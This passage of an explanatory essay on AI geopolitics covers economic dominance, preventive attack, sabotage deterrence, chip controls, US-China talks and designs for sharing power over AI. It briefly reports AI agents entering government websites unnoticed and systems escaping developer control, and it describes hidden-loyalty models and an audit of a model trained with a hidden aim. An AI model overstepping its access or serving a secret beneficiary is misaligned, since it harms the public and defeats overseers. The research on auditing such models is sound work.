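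Even a country with a huge technological lead may need allies, which can ask for something in return. Hendrycks and colleagues compare sole possession of superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, to the Conquistadors' advantage over the Aztecs. But Hernán Cortés was also helped by smallpox and by many thousands of local soldiers who hated Aztec rule.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

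A country could also become dominant without threatening anyone, if its economy grew much faster than everyone else's for long enough. Suppose that a country starts with a quarter of world output, roughly the American share, and grows by 25 per cent a year while the rest of the world grows by 3 per cent. After t years, the ratio of its output to everyone else's is

(0.25 ÷ 0.75) × (1.25 ÷ 1.03)ᵗ

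The country has 99 per cent of world output when it produces 99 times as much as the rest of the world, which takes about 29 years. If its output doubles every year, it takes about nine. The country would pass half of world output after about six years in the slower case and two in the faster one.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that growth might even speed up. Once AI and robots can do nearly all work, a country can invest its output in more of them, which produce more output. In the simplest version, a country's growth rate is proportional to its size. Suppose one country produces 2 units and grows by 10 per cent a year at first, while another produces 1 unit and grows by 5 per cent. After t years they produce

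2 ÷ (1 − 0.1t) and 1 ÷ (1 − 0.05t)

The larger economy starts out twice the size of the smaller one, and grows to three times its size after five years and eleven times after nine. The formula gives the larger economy infinite output in the tenth year, so it must fail before then.

Forethought calls its argument speculative and notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much. Even the slower case in its argument requires growth of 25 per cent a year for nearly three decades. China's extraordinary growth after 1978 was about 10 per cent a year for three decades.

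Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. If larger economies grow faster, countries that trade freely grow as a bloc, and a country with 25 per cent of world output would fall behind a bloc with the other 75 per cent. To outgrow the bloc, it would first need more than half of world output. Forethought thinks AI could bring the United States to that point, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would grow from 25 per cent to about 73 per cent (200 ÷ 275). The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

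No country is self-sufficient either. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to recreate the chip-making machines it buys from the Dutch company ASML, along with much else. But Forethought thinks a country might accept a temporary loss of output in return for permanent dominance, or separate from its trading partners gradually.

Copying is a more serious obstacle. China's DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying American companies' training techniques, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. If copying allowed the rest of the world to grow by 15 per cent a year instead of 3, the leader would need 68 years to reach a 99 per cent share. If the others also grew by 25 per cent a year but started five years later, the leader's share would stop rising at 47 per cent. If both doubled in size every year, a five-year head start would give the leader 90 per cent and a one-year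 head start 39 per cent.

Countries behind the leader would also own much of what AI needs. For example, Forethought imagines American AI systems telling workers in German factories how to build better robots. The robots would then be in Germany, where they could build more robots, and competition among American AI companies might let the factory owners keep most of the gains. Forethought concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. It thinks this would most likely happen if the United States and its allies extended today's controls on chip exports.

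A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* objects that leaks would become rare once AI replaced the human staff who know the secrets. That seems right for research, but people could still learn a lot from a robot sold abroad.

Growth on this scale would also face physical limits. By the time the leader in the slower case had 99 per cent of world output, its economy would be about 700 times its original size. The United States now uses about a sixth of the world's energy. If each dollar of output kept needing as much energy, an American economy of that size would use more than 100 times what the whole world uses today. Efficiency would reduce this, and Forethought points out that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a leader might look for more in space. But power stations, mines and rockets take time to build,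 and other countries would see them being built. Forethought deliberately leaves aside whether those countries would use force to stop the leader.

### Two rivals

In 1958, the political scientist A. F. K. Organski proposed power transition theory, which holds that a major war is most likely when a rising country that dislikes the existing order catches up with the dominant one. This contradicts the older idea of a balance of power, in which equally strong countries deter each other. Graham Allison later popularised a similar claim as the Thucydides Trap, named after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens. Allison counted 16 cases since about 1500 in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war.

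Critics dispute his choice of cases, and leaving out a few would change the proportion a lot. The United States overtook Britain around 1900 without a war between them. Organski's followers explain this by saying the Americans were broadly satisfied with the existing order, but it is hard to measure a country's satisfaction except by whether it later starts a war. Most of the transitions also predate nuclear weapons, which make a war between great powers far more destructive.

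The theory is awkward to apply to AI because the United States and China are catching up with each other in different ways. China makes more manufactured goods than the United States but has far less compute. American leaders could fear China's factories while Chinese leaders fear America's data centres, so each government might think its own position is getting worse.

Two rival powers can settle some questions quickly because few governments have to agree, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited the spread of nuclear weapons. But either may reject a deal that would benefit both if the other would gain more. Chatham House says competition between the United States and China has brought talks on global AI rules to a standstill. Countries outside the rivalry can gain from it, since both sides want their support.

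Rivals may also have less time to think. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a hypothetical twentieth century in which events happened ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when American and Soviet leaders came close to nuclear war, would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought the United States would have chosen a much riskier course if it had needed to decide within 24 hours.

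### Why a country might attack early

A country may have a reason to attack while its rival is still only expecting a lead. Suppose that countries A and B will divide 100 units of income a year for ten years. If they fight now, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning, the winner takes all the income, and the war costs each of them 50 units. Each can therefore expect

0.5 × 1,000 − 50 = 450

An even split without a war would give each of them 500, so both prefer peace. But next year A will finish an AI system that cuts B's chance of winning to 10 per cent. From a war over the remaining nine years, B could then expect only

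0.1 × 900 − 50 = 40

and A could make it accept little more than that. Even if A gave B all 100 units this year, B might end up with about 140. It does better by attacking now.

A could promise to keep dividing the income evenly, and might mean it, but nothing would force it to keep the promise once it had the system. James Fearon described this as a commitment problem in 1995. It can cause a war even when both sides know all the facts and would prefer the same peaceful deal to fighting.

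B would not attack if it were likely to fail. With a 15 per cent chance of winning now, it could expect only 100 units from a war, less than the 140. To attack, B would also have to believe that the AI system will work. A could make an attack less attractive by giving B something A could not take back, such as a working copy of the system, but A would then lose its lead.

Governments have seriously considered such attacks. The United States thought about crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues mention, but decided not to. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a larger, secret weapons programme. Bombing a data centre might likewise delay a rival by a year but make that rival more determined.

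### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage could keep relations between AI powers stable. Hendrycks and colleagues call this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If a country made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might secretly corrupt a training run, attack the data centre's computers or, in the extreme case, bomb the building. Knowing this, no country would make the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position, because such projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

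The strategy calls for governments to keep the arrangement stable by telling one another in advance how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see some of what happens inside them. It also calls for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and making more chips in the United States, so that the country would lose less in a conflict over Taiwan.

A bid for dominance through AI may look like an ordinary training run, which would make it harder to recognise than a missile launch. Suppose that a country watches 50 large AI projects abroad, one of which is a real bid. Its intelligence service has a 90 per cent chance of recognising the real bid and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly raising the alarm about each of the others. It could expect 0.9 correct alarms and 49 × 0.05 = 2.45 false ones, so almost three-quarters of its alarms would be false. If the country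 sabotaged every project that raised an alarm, most of its targets would be ordinary projects.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that such deterrence could be useful if a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage seemed close, and that it would slow both sides down. But it would probably only delay advanced AI, and it could lead to military escalation. If developers learned to protect their projects against hacking and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left, which would be dangerously unstable. Good security also protects models from theft, so strengthening it involves a tradeoff.

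*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes that great powers rely on mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience rather than threaten to attack each other to control AI. In a RAND study, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter enemies' new weapons, so that it could survive however the technology developed, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. If similar preparations raised B's chance of winning against A's new system in the example from 10 to 40 per cent, B could expect 0.4 × 900 − 50 = 310 units from a later war. With enough of this year's income as well, B might do almost as well by waiting as by attacking.

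*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by other RAND researchers, Burdette and Demelash, sets out the conditions under which AGI could tempt countries to go to war, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival. Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, summarises the paper as concluding that AGI could have this effect if people believe in powerful AI. This creates a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because leaders who understand what AI could do may prepare better but may also become more willing to attack.

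This is all theoretical, since no country is known to have attacked another to stop it from building advanced AI. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), published by Perry World House and RAND, presents differing views on whether the danger would be greatest during the race itself or in the ambiguous period before AGI, when nobody is sure how close anyone is to building it.

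### Many capable countries

With two major powers there is only one relationship that could lead to a major war. With n powers there are

n(n − 1) ÷ 2

so ten powers have 45. Kenneth Waltz argued in 1979 that two-power systems are more stable, because each side knows whom to watch and cannot leave the job to an ally. Karl Deutsch and David Singer had argued the opposite in 1964. A country with many possible rivals can't concentrate on any one of them, and today's opponent may be tomorrow's partner. History can't settle the argument, because the only clear example of a two-power world, the Cold War, was also the first with nuclear weapons.

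The spread of AI could make it harder to tell which country is behind a cyberattack. If only two countries can carry out a certain kind of attack, the victim knows whom to suspect, but if twenty can, the victim may retaliate against the wrong one or not at all, so attackers have less to fear.

Weaker countries bargain better when many countries supply AI. A government that can choose among AI systems from ten countries doesn't have to support any one of those countries at the United Nations to keep its hospitals' software working. But having many suppliers also makes common rules harder to agree on and enforce. If nine countries banned the release of models that could help make biological weapons, the tenth could still publish one, and it would soon be available everywhere.

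### Depending on foreign AI

When a country depends on foreign AI, the supplier's government can spy on the country's traffic or cut off its access. Farrell and Newman found these two kinds of power in other networks and call them the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect. Their main example is SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 because of European sanctions.

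How badly a cut-off hurts depends on what a country is importing. As a rough guide,

damage = monthly loss × (months to find a replacement − months that existing supplies last)

or nothing if the supplies last long enough. Suppose that losing a foreign model would cost a country's hospitals $10 million a month. If they use it through a foreign cloud, it stops at once, and six months without a replacement cost $60 million. If they run an open-weight model on chips they already own, an export ban doesn't stop it. The chips may work for several more years, although the hospitals can't expand or buy better ones. Cloud services and closed models therefore give a supplier leverage within days, while chips give it leverage over a country's growth.

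The United States extended its controls on AI chip exports in November 2026. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a new rule requires licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It is meant to stop Chinese companies from using American chips through data centres in other countries. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt, so a Malaysian cloud company may need permission to equip a data centre when an American competitor in Malaysia does not. The rule also gives third countries a reason to rent from American clouds, which would make them depend on the United States for cloud services as well as chips.

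Restricting chip exports can weaken a country's leverage over time by encouraging buyers to make their own chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip China can buy under licence, but that Chinese buyers have ordered few. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips, although he thought China was probably many years behind. If China succeeds, the United States will lose both the sales and the leverage. Suppliers also depend on one another. American companies need Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines, and China supplies most of the world's gallium.

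### How middle powers and poorer countries are responding

Few countries can afford to compete in building the most advanced AI, so most are trying to secure access to AI made elsewhere. Chatham House reports that worry about access has made middle powers less keen on strict regulation. Poorer countries mostly depend on American or Chinese technology, and many put access to infrastructure, data and compute ahead of writing their own rules. Even the European Union, which passed the best-known AI law, has moved towards a softer approach to regulation.

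Some countries are funding their own models. India's government subsidises compute for domestic developers, and South Korea has held a government competition among companies to build national models. In 2025, Swiss public universities released Apertus, an open-weight model that they trained on text in more than a thousand languages, using a public supercomputer that runs on Nvidia chips. A domestic model protects a country if a foreign developer withdraws its service, but not if chip exports to that country are banned.

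Military spending may help some middle powers more than general-purpose models would. A separate Chatham House analysis describes how South Korea's large companies have turned defence work into exports, and how Ukraine has used its wartime experience to build drones that reportedly often outperform Western ones. Gulf states and the American military have brought in Ukrainian experts to help defend against Iranian drones. By some measures, Israel has the world's seventh-largest AI industry, although it ranks 29th in GDP and 97th in population. Venture capital investment in European military and dual-use AI grew by around 80 per cent in 2025, from a low base. These countries have specialised in particular uses of AI instead of trying to match the leaders' models, which fits Ding's emphasis on using a technology well, although few others would want to gain experience through war as Ukraine did.

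Countries are also joining coalitions such as Pax Silica, an American-led group built around secure supply chains for AI. Chatham House describes it as based on what its members can do for one another economically and no longer on shared democratic values. Such a group may last, because every member has something the others need. But a country without a chip industry, minerals or money to invest has little to offer it.

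China is courting many of the countries outside that group. According to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai in July that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices" and offered to help developing countries. At a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies in New Delhi, he proposed a shared open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform. President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

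The open-weight models and shared cloud that China offers would create different kinds of dependence. China can't switch off a model that Kenya has already downloaded, but it could stop publishing new ones, and the model may reflect Chinese censorship. Whoever ran the shared cloud could monitor and disconnect its users, as American cloud companies and the US government can now.

Neither offer solves the first problem many poorer countries face, which is a lack of electricity and internet access. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) notes that 750 million people lack stable electricity and more than two billion have no internet connection. It also cites a United Nations study of several prominent efforts to govern AI, which found that seven rich countries took part in all of them and more than a hundred countries took part in none. Many people in those hundred countries worry more about missing out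 on AI than about its misuse.

### Companies in diplomacy

AI companies now negotiate over matters that governments used to settle with one another. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes how the companies asked governments for rules at the United Nations Security Council in September 2026 while planning their own body to write some. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been meeting since July to create this standards authority, which they hope to launch by early 2027. It would decide, among other things, how companies report incidents.

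On 29 September, technology executives and Trump signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits. The auditors would report to a committee of each company's board, and no public authority would see the reports. Görgen objects that this gives authority over AI to the companies whose systems had just escaped their control, and that poorer countries were absent from the meetings.

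Companies have influence partly because they know more than the officials who deal with them. Chatham House contrasts an estimated $527 billion of capital spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026 with the €1 billion that the EU set aside to enforce its AI law. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, since regulators don't need to build AI infrastructure to oversee it. But regulators often lack the compute and staff to test a frontier model themselves, so they rely on what its developer tells them.

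A company can also affect a war directly. Elon Musk has said that in 2022 he refused a Ukrainian request to switch on his company's Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, which left Ukraine's government to plan around a foreign businessman's decision.

Yet a company is still subject to its own government's power. When Washington ordered Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5, no foreign customer could prevent it. Chatham House also finds that American technology companies are increasingly willing to present themselves as serving American power. In 2018, Google limited its work on a Pentagon AI project after its employees protested, but by 2026 several large companies were openly taking part in it. Foreign governments have less reason to treat such a company as neutral, even when it is only selling them software for schools.

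### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China have started to discuss the risks of AI while competing over it. On 24 September 2026, China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue within their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials had also met about AI outside those talks, in Geneva in 2024. During Xi's visit to Washington later that week, the governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue, with the next round in November, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

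The two official texts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and China calls it AI. The difference is mostly due to Trump's dislike of the word "artificial", but a treaty would need one definition. If it covered only superintelligence in Hendrycks and colleagues' sense, neither country would have anything to restrict yet.

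Bessent described the aims on 10 November, saying he expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in charge, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US government announced the new restrictions on chips in overseas data centres. Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and for AI that always stays under human control. It also reports agreement on an action plan for "strategic stability", but does not mention a new round of the AI dialogue.

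The day after the meeting, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that none of the written statements released after the talks included this agreement. An earlier, narrower promise was better documented. In 2024, both governments published accounts of a meeting at which Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

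Bessent's wording is also vague. He spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions" and also of no "major" operation starting without it. An officer given five seconds to approve a list of targets is involved, but may not be deciding anything. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to act faster than its opponents, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on its recommendations unless somebody defines which decisions humans must make.

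A hotline for AI incidents could help governments even if they don't settle their other disagreements about AI. If an AI agent from an American company broke into a Chinese power grid during a test, the Chinese government might think it was an attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after messages between them had moved slowly during the Cuban missile crisis. But a hotline only works if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

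Governments also can't report what they don't know. Görgen writes that OpenAI failed to notice its agents getting into American government websites in mid-2026, and that outside researchers discovered the intrusions. OpenAI also took weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. Washington and Beijing could use their channel to share such information only after the companies had provided it.

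Presidents Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Their disputes over chips remained unresolved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### Can states check each other's promises?

A promise about AI would help with the commitment problem only if the other side could detect a breach in time to respond. Chips are the easiest thing to check, because few factories make advanced ones and large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Inspectors could also count chips without seeing any secret software. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest building chips that can report their location.

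Checking what the chips are doing is harder. Suppose a country declares 200 large data centres and uses four for training it has promised not to do. Inspectors who visited 50 at random would have about a 69 per cent chance of visiting at least one of the four. They would then have to recognise the forbidden training, which might require access to the model. Chatham House says China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential parameters and training processes. American companies are unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors either.

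Inspections could also make an attack easier. Under MAIM, each side threatens to sabotage the other's data centres, and a list of the centres' locations, power supplies and security arrangements would help saboteurs plan. Governments would have to reveal enough to show they were keeping their promise, but not enough to help someone destroy the project.

The promise that Bessent described would be harder still to check. Nuclear missiles are physical objects, so American and Soviet inspectors could count them and watch crews destroy them under a treaty signed in 1987. But a software setting can determine whether a weapon needs human approval to attack, so an army could show inspectors a system that waits for an officer's approval and change the setting the same evening.

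## Can power over AI be shared without spreading its most dangerous uses?

People who want to share power over AI want to limit the strongest actor's lead, so that no company or government can do as it likes with everyone else. They also want to limit how many people can use AI to cause mass harm, and these aims can conflict. If a developer published its best model, including any ability to help design a virus, its lead would shrink but many more people could use the model in an attack. If a government locked the same model in a military laboratory, few people could use it that way, but nobody outside could check what the government did with it.

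Some proposals share power over AI without spreading its most dangerous uses, usually by sharing something narrower than the whole model. A court may need help with a million documents but not with viruses. An auditor needs to see how a developer trained a model, which doesn't require having a copy of it.

### One project or several?

One argument for a single project is that competition discourages caution. A developer that expects a rival's release next month has a reason to cut its safety tests short, while one with no rivals could pause for months if a test turned up something worrying. Thieves would also have fewer places to steal a dangerous model from, and it would be clearer who was responsible if something went wrong. 80,000 Hours, which is very worried about concentrated power, accepts that a sole developer might be under less pressure to neglect safety, and that misuse would be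 much less likely if only one actor had dangerous capabilities.

An invented example shows what is at stake. Suppose that each project has a 2 per cent chance a year of losing control of a dangerous model, through an accident or theft, and that these risks are independent. With one project the risk is 2 per cent a year. With five it is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6 per cent

Now suppose that each project's leaders also have a 2 per cent chance a year of trying to seize power with their AI. The leaders of a single project face no rival with comparable AI, so assume they succeed. With five projects, attempts are more common, but if the others can stop nine out of ten, the risk of a successful one is about

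5 × 2 per cent × 0.1 = 1 per cent

Merging the five projects would therefore cut the first risk by almost four-fifths but double the second. Nobody knows the numbers needed to judge whether that would be worthwhile.

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson conclude that a single Western project would probably be worse than several because it would concentrate power, though they call this very uncertain. Rival developers have the expertise and the incentive to expose one another's misconduct. Competition also makes them sell good AI to everyone else, which keeps the rest of the world from falling too far behind. A single project would also probably be closer to the American government than any of several would be, since a president could work more closely with one project than with many.

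Hadshar and Davidson also doubt some of the benefits. Pooling the West's compute might speed up its research, but bureaucracy might slow it down, and China might respond by merging its own projects. A single project would be harder to steal from but a more tempting target. In the example, if extra attacks raised its yearly risk from 2 to 10 per cent, it would be no safer than the five projects.

They concede that one project would probably mean less racing between Western companies. Their conclusion also depends on their estimate that the chance of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control is below 10 per cent. Someone who put it at 50 per cent could accept most of their analysis and still prefer one project. They say they would reconsider if governments proved unable to secure several projects, or if somebody designed convincing limits on a single one.

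Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favours one project run by several democracies, but accepts that such a project might be more prone to abuse of power and less innovative than well-regulated companies.

Hadshar and Davidson argue that two developers can survive if total revenue is more than twice the cost of training, though some people think that cost will leave only one. If training costs each developer $10 billion and they evenly split a $25 billion market, each keeps $2.5 billion.

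They think the design of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. For example, a central project could do only the main training and the safety tests, while several companies adapted its models and competed to sell them. Alternatively, the law could require the leading developer to sell model parameters to other AGI projects, covering any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods. If the leader's effective compute grew tenfold each year, its rivals would be at most about a year behind. This would limit the lead without releasing the models to the public, but every buyer would be another target for thieves, and a regulator would have to decide who counted as an AGI project.

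### Access for those who check the government

Tiered access gives users different levels of a model's capabilities according to risk and vetting, and it already governs who can use Mythos for cyber security. 80,000 Hours suggests sharing the best capabilities widely where this is safe, and otherwise with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and auditors. Without such access, a parliamentary committee using a two-year-old chatbot may struggle to find the problems in a surveillance programme that a ministry planned with a frontier model.

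Giving access to a few thousand more vetted users would add far less danger than giving it to everyone. Most oversight does not require the most dangerous capabilities.

Deciding who approves applicants for access is difficult. The joint review that Anthropic and the American government use for Mythos would be awkward if a committee investigating the government applied, because the government would help decide whether to approve it. A law could instead automatically give the legislature and the courts the same access as the executive, and forbid ministers and the developer from reading the queries those bodies make. This could still fail if the governing party controlled the committee, or if nobody on the committee knew how to use the model.

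### Finding out whom a model serves

Overseers also need to know how a developer intends its models to behave. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents describing the intended behavior, and outsiders can search them for gaps, such as the lack of a rule against helping an official cancel an election. Publishing these rules gives attackers almost no new capability. But the developer decides what the rules say, and publishing a rule does not prove that the model follows it. A version built for an army might follow different rules, so a disclosure law would need to cover such versions, perhaps through confidential reports to a legislative committee.

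An audit can check whether the model follows the rules. The most worrying failure would be a hidden loyalty, where a system appears to serve its users but secretly favours whoever tampered with its training. 80,000 Hours describes how such a system could pass its loyalty on to later models, including ones that armies and governments use. Auditors could examine the training data, check who was able to change the training, and test the model in situations where a suspected beneficiary would gain.

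In a related exercise in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden aim, though not a loyalty to any person, and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. This suggests that whoever controls auditors' access largely controls what they find, though one small exercise does not show that auditors would catch a skilled saboteur. Auditors can have this access without spreading the model if they work on the developer's premises.

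An audit for hidden loyalties would also miss the simplest danger, a government openly ordering a military AI system to obey the president rather than the law. Legislators would have to forbid such orders.

Employees may notice problems that auditors miss. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right, an employer can dismiss someone immediately, and a court may then take years to decide whether the dismissal was legal.

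California passed a law in 2025 that protects some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. Laws like this can limit both misuse and abuse of power if staff report dangerous technical details to a vetted official instead of a newspaper. But if that official works for the president, the law does little to expose the president's own misconduct. Automation could also make whistleblowing rarer, because a developer that replaces most of its researchers with AI will have far fewer people who could object.

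### Location, competition and ownership

80,000 Hours also proposes building data centres in democracies outside the United States. A host country could cut off a data centre's electricity, which would give it a veto over what happened there. But it could not make the owner do anything useful, and the owner might move the work to another country within hours. The host would still need American permission to import many of the chips. The effect on misuse depends on what the data centres hold, since every site with a copy of a dangerous model needs protection from thieves.

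Competition law can stop a leading company from buying its rivals, and can sometimes make it share its technology. In 1956, the American telephone monopoly AT&T settled a competition case by agreeing to license nearly 8,000 patents without charge, including those on the transistor. This helped other companies build an electronics industry. A court could order an AI developer to sell access to its models on fair terms, which would let others use the models without the parameters being published.

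Governments could use competition law to limit an AI developer's power, but judges would be able to block them, and court cases are slow. The American government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the court did not find Google liable until August 2024. An AI developer could get far ahead of its rivals in that time. Competition law can also hinder safety, because rivals that agree to delay their products may be breaking it. Governments might therefore need to exempt agreements about specific dangers and make sure companies don't use the exemption to fix prices.

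Public ownership could mean anything from a state laboratory to a few shares in a private company. A national fund that owned 10 per cent of every large developer could pay citizens a share of the profits, but 10 per cent would not let it stop a dangerous release. A government could also hold a golden share, which gives its owner a veto over certain decisions, as Britain does in the defence company BAE Systems. Full ownership would limit private power the most, but it would also give ministers the most control and do the least to check how they used it.

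Mixed control has a precedent in COMSAT, a private company that Congress set up in 1962 to run American satellite communications. Telephone companies and other carriers chose six of its fifteen directors, public shareholders chose six, and the president chose three, so none of them could control the board alone. But public ownership by itself has little effect on misuse, which depends on who the owners allow to use the technology.

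### Intelsat for AI

COMSAT also managed Intelsat, the organisation that built the first worldwide satellite communications system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States could have built the system alone. It chose to work with partners partly to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and partly because it feared that AT&T would otherwise have a monopoly. It set up Intelsat with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia in 1964.

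Members' votes depended on how much they were expected to use the system. The United States began with 60.1 per cent, and the rules prevented its share from falling below 50.5, so it could veto anything. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 per cent from other members. If members had not agreed after 60 days, the requirement for some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, fell to 8.5 per cent, the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. Europe could therefore delay a launch but not block it. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

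Intelsat's satellites covered every continent by 1969, in time for the broadcast of the moon landing. New agreements in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent. Intelsat later lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

Forethought proposes an AGI project founded by nine countries: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would get 52 per cent of the shares, and the other eight founders would split 15 per cent. Other countries and investors would get the rest, but companies would have no votes. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. Non-member countries that also stopped training them could buy access to the project's AI and would receive some of the profits.

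A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or publishing its parameters, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. If every share carried a vote, the United States would need another

66.7 − 52 = 14.7 percentage points

as well as five other founders. Any four founders could block a major decision, and so could the United States by itself. But starting a larger training run is not on the list of major decisions, although two-thirds of the votes would have to approve the project's general safety policy.

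Forethought adds physical safeguards in case the United States tries to take over. Half of the data centres would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches to shut them down. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and six of the nine would have to agree to unlock it. These safeguards might fail against a determined attempt, because the chips have to read a model to run it. A government that seized a data centre might therefore be able to copy the model without the other founders' parts.

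Control would be shared much more widely than in an American project, but would still be far from global. Forethought sets aside 5 per cent of the shares to be divided among countries by population, and another 5 per cent to be divided equally among them. India has about 18 per cent of the world's people, but would receive only about 1 per cent of the shares unless it bought more. Forethought admits that this is unjust, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible version. The injustice could matter a great deal if the first project to build AGI becomes a world government in practice, a possibility that Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers.

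It is also unclear whether such a project would prevent misuse. A commenter on a forum version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* doubts that so many partners could keep the technology from spreading. A stolen model could help someone kill thousands of people, while a rival satellite system was only a commercial nuisance. Splitting the model among the founders would help, but involving more countries would also give spies more staff and buildings to target.

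The most encouraging part of Intelsat's history is the bargaining. The United States accepted a smaller vote in 1973 because it had promised in 1964 to renegotiate. Forethought's draft treaty includes a similar promise of a permanent agreement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But AGI might give the United States the means to ignore its partners, which satellites did not. Its partners would do better to insist on their safeguards at the start, while the project still needs Dutch machines and Japanese materials.

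### When the overseer becomes the danger

Most of these arrangements need a government to inspect companies or decide who gets access. This is why 80,000 Hours worries that closer supervision could help officials seize power. An agency that can stop a model's release learns about the model before the public does, and it may get to use the model first and decide who else can. If the agency can also order changes to how the model behaves, a president who controlled it could make the model help the president's allies and refuse to help investigators.

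Each of these powers also has a good use. When the American government made Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5, it gave national security as the reason, and the danger may well have been real. A worse government could give the same reason for denying a model to the opposition or to a newspaper investigating the government. The public might be unable to tell whether the danger was real, because the evidence would be secret.

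If there were a single AI project, officials who wanted to use AI unlawfully would need to win over only one organisation. With several projects, one developer could refuse an unlawful order and tell a court about it. But having several developers is not enough if they all depend on the same licence, because one official could threaten to shut them all down.

One remedy is to divide the work among separate bodies. The agency that inspects models would not be allowed to use them for its own purposes, and the ministries that use them could not change their rules without another body's approval. No body could give itself more access unless others agreed. It makes sense to let one agency stop a dangerous release quickly, but its order should lapse after, say, 90 days unless the legislature renews it.

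Even a well-designed check can fail if the government can dismiss the people in charge of it. In January 2025, President Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, who investigate misconduct in federal agencies. A judge later ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. The heads of an AI inspectorate inside the executive branch could be dismissed in the same way. 80,000 Hours suggests concentrating on work that is hard for people seeking to seize power to misuse. It thinks transparency measures and audits would help them less than detailed studies of how someone could seize power.

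### What companies promised in September 2026

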